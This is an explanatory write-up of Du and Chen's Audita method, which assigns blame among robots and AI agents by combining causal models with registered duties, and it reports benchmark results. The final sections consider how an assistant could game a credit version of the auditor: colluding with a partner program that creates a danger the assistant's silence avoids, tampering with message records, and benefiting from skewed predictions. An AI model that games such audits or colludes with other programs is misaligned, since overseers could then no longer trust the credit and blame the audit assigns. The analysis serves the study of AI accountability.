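A test's designers can decide in advance what the agent should have done. After an accident, an investigator has to work out which of the countless things that nobody did actually mattered. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, present a method for groups of robots and AI agents that uses duties to narrow these down. It works as follows:

1. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The operator registers each agent's duties.
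2. The investigator declares the outcome to explain, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. A structural-equation model then gets a variable for every relevant message. It also gets an absence variable for every action that a duty required and nobody took, such as a halt command that a supervisor never sent.
3. A production test removes commands whose effects never reached the outcome. An unsent command has no effects to trace, so the method assesses it through its absence variable.
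4. Halpern's 2015 definition picks out the actual causes. Each gets a grade of 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of variables changed together and |W| the number held fixed.
5. The method reruns the events with each cause changed, and reports the cause only if the outcome becomes less likely.
6. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and was also a cause.

Suppose a machine starts up during a repair and injures a worker because the supervisor never sent a halt. The halt alone would have prevented the injury, so the omission's grade is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The command that started the machine may also be a cause, but whoever sent it breached no duty. Audita avoids the problem of too many omissions by leaving out of the model people such as a passing colleague who could have cut the power but whose job didn't include stopping the machine.

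To test the method, Du and Chen built a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated incidents, based on 42 public records of robot accidents. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. For omissions, Audita's error was 0 with the duties and 0.5 without them. Language models that had to name a culprit also had an error of 0.5, and Shapley values had an error of 0.667.

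In another 74 incidents like the repair incident, Audita blamed only the omission. The language models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of candidates included the one who had stayed silent. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed nobody, but the language models always named someone, even though "none" was an option.

Audita's perfect scores show that it computes its own definition accurately, not that the definition is right, because the benchmark's correct answers rest on the same ideas of duty and graded responsibility. The language models' failures are more informative, since most people would agree that a silent supervisor can be at fault and that some accidents have no culprit.

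Du and Chen also studied a team of language models solving maths problems, in which several models proposed answers and another combined them. Audita had an error of 0.159, against 0.589 for a language-model judge, and didn't need the correct answers. But with the smallest model they tried, Shapley values were more accurate, with an error of 0.041 against Audita's 0.111.

The verdicts depend heavily on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, 69.8% of the culpability findings changed.

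### From blame to credit

Audita accepts any outcome that an investigator can define, so the outcome could be "the user finished satisfied" as easily as an injury. But the rest of the method would need more work before it could credit an assistant for staying quiet.

The model has absence variables only for actions that a duty required. An assistant that rightly kept quiet omitted no required action, so its silence wouldn't appear in the model. A designer could add a variable for each forbidden action that an agent avoided. But a rule against interrupting people while they write would apply to all forty programs on the user's computer, so the model would again include too many omissions, and the method would have no way to divide the credit among the programs.

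Credit for inaction also needs a test to replace breach of duty, which is used to assign blame. If obeying the rules is enough, every program that did no wrong earns credit, including one that crashed. The auditor could require a signed record showing that the assistant drafted a suggestion and withheld it. This would exclude the crashed program, but it would also encourage assistants to draft terrible suggestions just to withhold them.

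The protection against false blame doesn't carry over to credit either. Du and Chen simulated insiders who arranged events so that an innocent agent became a genuine cause of an accident. The insiders succeeded in all 600 attempts, but Audita never found the agent culpable, because it had breached no duty. When credit is being assigned, a clean record helps a schemer. Suppose a second program is set to flood the user with alerts as soon as the assistant speaks. The user's satisfaction then depends on the assistant's silence, and the assistant has followed every rule, so it gets full credit for avoiding a danger that its partner created.

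Audita partly answers this, since it can also identify agents who made someone else's conduct decisive by departing from an agreed standard. If the standard ruled out the partner's trick, an auditor could use that finding to cancel the assistant's credit. The safeguards on the record would also still be useful. When an agent's own messages all pass verification, forging or deleting messages can't raise the lowest degree of responsibility that the evidence supports for that agent. If the auditor gave credit at that level, such an assistant would gain nothing by tampering.

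Step 5 is harder to adapt because a real afternoon can't be rerun like a simulation. The auditor would have to rely on a prediction, and an assistant that gets credit for staying silent benefits from any prediction that makes interrupting look worse.
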